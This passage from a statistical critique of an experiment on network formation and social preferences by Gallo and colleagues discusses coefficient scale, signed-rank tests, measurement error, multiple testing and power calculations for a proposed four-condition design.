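| Purely selfish participant | 0.453 | −0.008 | −0.461 | 1.7 |
| Stable network | −0.135 | −1.285 | −1.150 | About 4 |

The change for selfishness has a p-value of about 0.08, so it could well be due to chance. The change for stable networks is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation. The evidence that people responded more to the network after practice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their social preferences mattered less.

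The two selfishness estimates are not really independent, because the same people played in both phases. Someone who deletes more links than others in Phase 1 probably does so in Phase 2 as well, which would make the estimates positively correlated and their difference more precise. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard error falls to 0.22 and the p-value to 0.04. The result for stable networks is less sensitive to the correlation. Even in the worst possible case, a correlation of −1, the change would be more than two and a half standard errors.

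The scale of the coefficients is a more serious problem. A logit coefficient measures how strongly something affects a choice relative to the unexplained variation in choices. If people make fewer careless choices in Phase 2, every coefficient moves further from zero, even if their motives stay the same.

If the unexplained variation in Phase 2 had half the standard deviation it had in Phase 1, we would have to halve the Phase 2 coefficients and their standard errors to put the two phases on the same scale. The change for selfishness would then have a p-value of about 0.03, and the change for stable networks would shrink to 0.51, just under two standard errors. This one plausible assumption about carelessness would therefore reverse which of the two changes is significant.

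A change of scale can't explain the whole pattern, because it would move both coefficients away from zero or both towards it. Gallo and colleagues could properly test the changes in both coefficients with a single regression on the data from both phases, and reduce the scale problem by comparing deletion rates in percentage points.

### How far people's play with humans differed from their play with computers

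The z-scores for the comparison with computers come from a signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two sets of results by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. If all the differences are the same size, the z-score depends only on how many go each way, so it can be roughly converted into the share of results that were worse with people.

| Share of optimal decisions | z-score | Observations | Worse with people | Better with people | Share worse with people (95% interval) |
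|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 compared with computers | −3.538 | 82 | 57 | 25 | 70% (60% to 79%) |
| Phase 2 compared with computers | −1.006 | 171 | 92 | 79 | 54% (46% to 61%) |

The share fell by 16 percentage points, about 2.5 standard errors if the observations are independent, so the gap between play with people and play with computers probably narrowed. But the Phase 2 data are compatible both with no gap and with one in which 61% of the results were worse with people and 39% were better. They are too imprecise to show that the remaining influence of preferences and beliefs is secondary.

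Each participant could supply up to three observations in a phase, so the 171 observations could come from as few as 57 people. If 57 people each supplied three, and each person's observations had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for Phase 2 would widen to between 43% and 64%.

Gallo and colleagues also don't say whether they left out ties, meaning participants who did equally well in both conditions. A signed-rank test usually drops ties, and the small number of observations in Phase 1, compared with 225 participants, suggests that many participants were left out for some reason. If they were left out because they tied, the percentages above describe only the participants whose play differed, and the typical participant played equally well with people and computers.

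The choice between one-sided and two-sided tests also matters. Gallo and colleagues tested specifically whether people deleted more links in stable networks when playing with people. In a one-sided test, the three z-scores for Phase 2 give p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a p-value of 0.09 as marginal evidence for an effect. The three results come largely from the same observations, so they are not independent evidence, but they are still a poor basis for concluding that there is no effect.

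### What a noisy measure hides

Gallo and colleagues measured selfishness with a single decision about whether to share a dollar. A generous person might keep the dollar because she misread the screen or was in a bad mood, and a selfish person might share it to look good. Misclassifying people this way makes selfishness appear less important than it is.

Suppose half of the participants are selfish and delete a link 70% of the time, and the other half are generous and delete one 50% of the time. Suppose the dictator game misclassifies 20% of each type. The people it classifies as selfish will then delete a link in 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of cases, and the people it classifies as generous in 54%. The measured difference is 12 percentage points, while the true difference is 20. An experiment would need almost three times as many participants to detect the smaller difference with the same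 power.

Even if selfishness and network shape had equally large effects on behaviour, network shape would appear to have the larger one. This is because the experimenters assigned the networks, so they knew exactly which one each person was playing on, but they had only a rough indication of who was selfish.

Measurement error doesn't explain why the selfishness coefficient fell between the phases, since the same classification applied to both. But it does make the range of effects compatible with the Phase 2 data wider than the confidence interval. Researchers could estimate how often they misclassify someone, and correct for it, by having participants play the dictator game twice and measuring how often the two decisions agree. If each decision independently misclassifies 20% of people, the two should agree for 68% of them.

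The correction would not help if the dictator game measures the wrong thing. Someone may be generous with a windfall but feel no obligation to a neighbour who might delete a link. She would make the same choice in the dictator game every time, but that choice would still poorly predict how she plays on a network.

### Why significant results can mislead too

A small experiment can also make an effect look larger than it is. The standard error for selfishness in Phase 1 was 0.190, so only an estimate above 0.37 or below −0.37 could be significant. If the true coefficient was 0.2 in both phases, which is close to the average of the two estimates, the chance of a significant result in Phase 1 would be 18%, and the average significant positive estimate would be 0.48, more than twice the true value. A modest, constant effect could therefore produce a significant estimate like 0.453 in Phase 1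 by chance, then a non-significant one in Phase 2.

Makin and Orban de Xivry show the same problem by simulating correlations between unrelated variables. The correlations that were significant by chance were roughly between 0.5 and 0.75 with 15 people, and between 0.2 and 0.25 with 100. A large effect in a small sample is therefore not especially convincing, because a smaller one could not have been significant.

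The risk of a false positive grows with the number of tests. An experiment that varies three things at once has seven possible main effects and interactions, and Makin and Orban de Xivry note that the chance of at least one false positive among them is about 30%. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction).

None of Gallo and colleagues' three hypotheses was about the dictator game. In Phase 1, the selfishness coefficient has a p-value of about 0.017, which rises to 0.07 after a correction for just four tests. The coefficient is significant in all five of their Phase 1 regressions, but these use the same 599 decisions and differ only in how they group the networks. The difference between single and linked rings has a p-value of about 0.00006, which would remain significant after a correction for hundreds of tests, although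 it doesn't account for people in the same session influencing one another.

Correcting for many tests also reduces power. If an effect is significant only before the correction, the researcher should be less confident that it exists, but has no new reason to think that it doesn't.

### How many people the four-condition experiment would need

The experiment that varies both how the programs play and who receives their points needs a large sample because its most interesting result is an interaction. In the invented results for a triangle, changing who received the points raised the share of participants who kept all their links from 80% to 84% with optimal programs, and from 60% to 80% with programs that repeated earlier choices.

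If a proportion p of the participants in a condition keep their links, each person's choice has a variance of p(1 − p). For the four conditions, these variances add up to

V = 0.16 + 0.134 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.694

The interaction of 16 percentage points is the difference between two differences, so the uncertainty in all four conditions affects it. With n people in each condition, its variance is V/n. The average effect of changing how the programs play uses the same four percentages, but it is the average of two differences (20 and 4), so its variance is only V/(4n). For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed per condition is

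n = 7.85 × V/d² for an interaction of size d

n = 7.85 × V/(4d²) for an average effect of size d

Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many if the interaction is half as large.

| Aim | People per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an average effect of 12 points | 95 | 380 |
| Detect an interaction of 16 points | 213 | 852 |
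| Detect an interaction of 8 points | 852 | 3,408 |
| Show that an interaction is smaller than 5 points, if it is really zero | About 2,200 | About 8,800 |

The last row is for an equivalence test with 80% power, assuming that 80% of people keep their links in every condition. Showing that preferences and beliefs don't affect each other takes about ten times as many people as detecting the 16-point interaction.

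With 225 participants, as in Gallo and colleagues' experiment, the chance of detecting the 16-point interaction would be about 30%. The estimate would have to be at least 22 points to be significant, so any significant result would exaggerate the true effect of 16 points.

These numbers are based on each participant playing one round and counting as an independent observation. Independence is easier to achieve here than in an ordinary network experiment because programs make all the other decisions, so participants can't influence one another. Within each session, the experimenter should randomly assign people to all four conditions, so that a talkative group or a confusing explanation affects every condition. The programs should also draw on the choices of many earlier participants, or the results may depend on the habits of a few.

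If each participant played in all four conditions, and a person's choices in different conditions had a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need about 107 people instead of 852. But someone who has just watched optimal programs keep all their links may expect the same from programs that copy people, which would hide the difference in beliefs that the experiment is meant to measure. A reasonable compromise is to recruit all 852, have everyone play all four conditions in random order, and base the main test on the first round alone.
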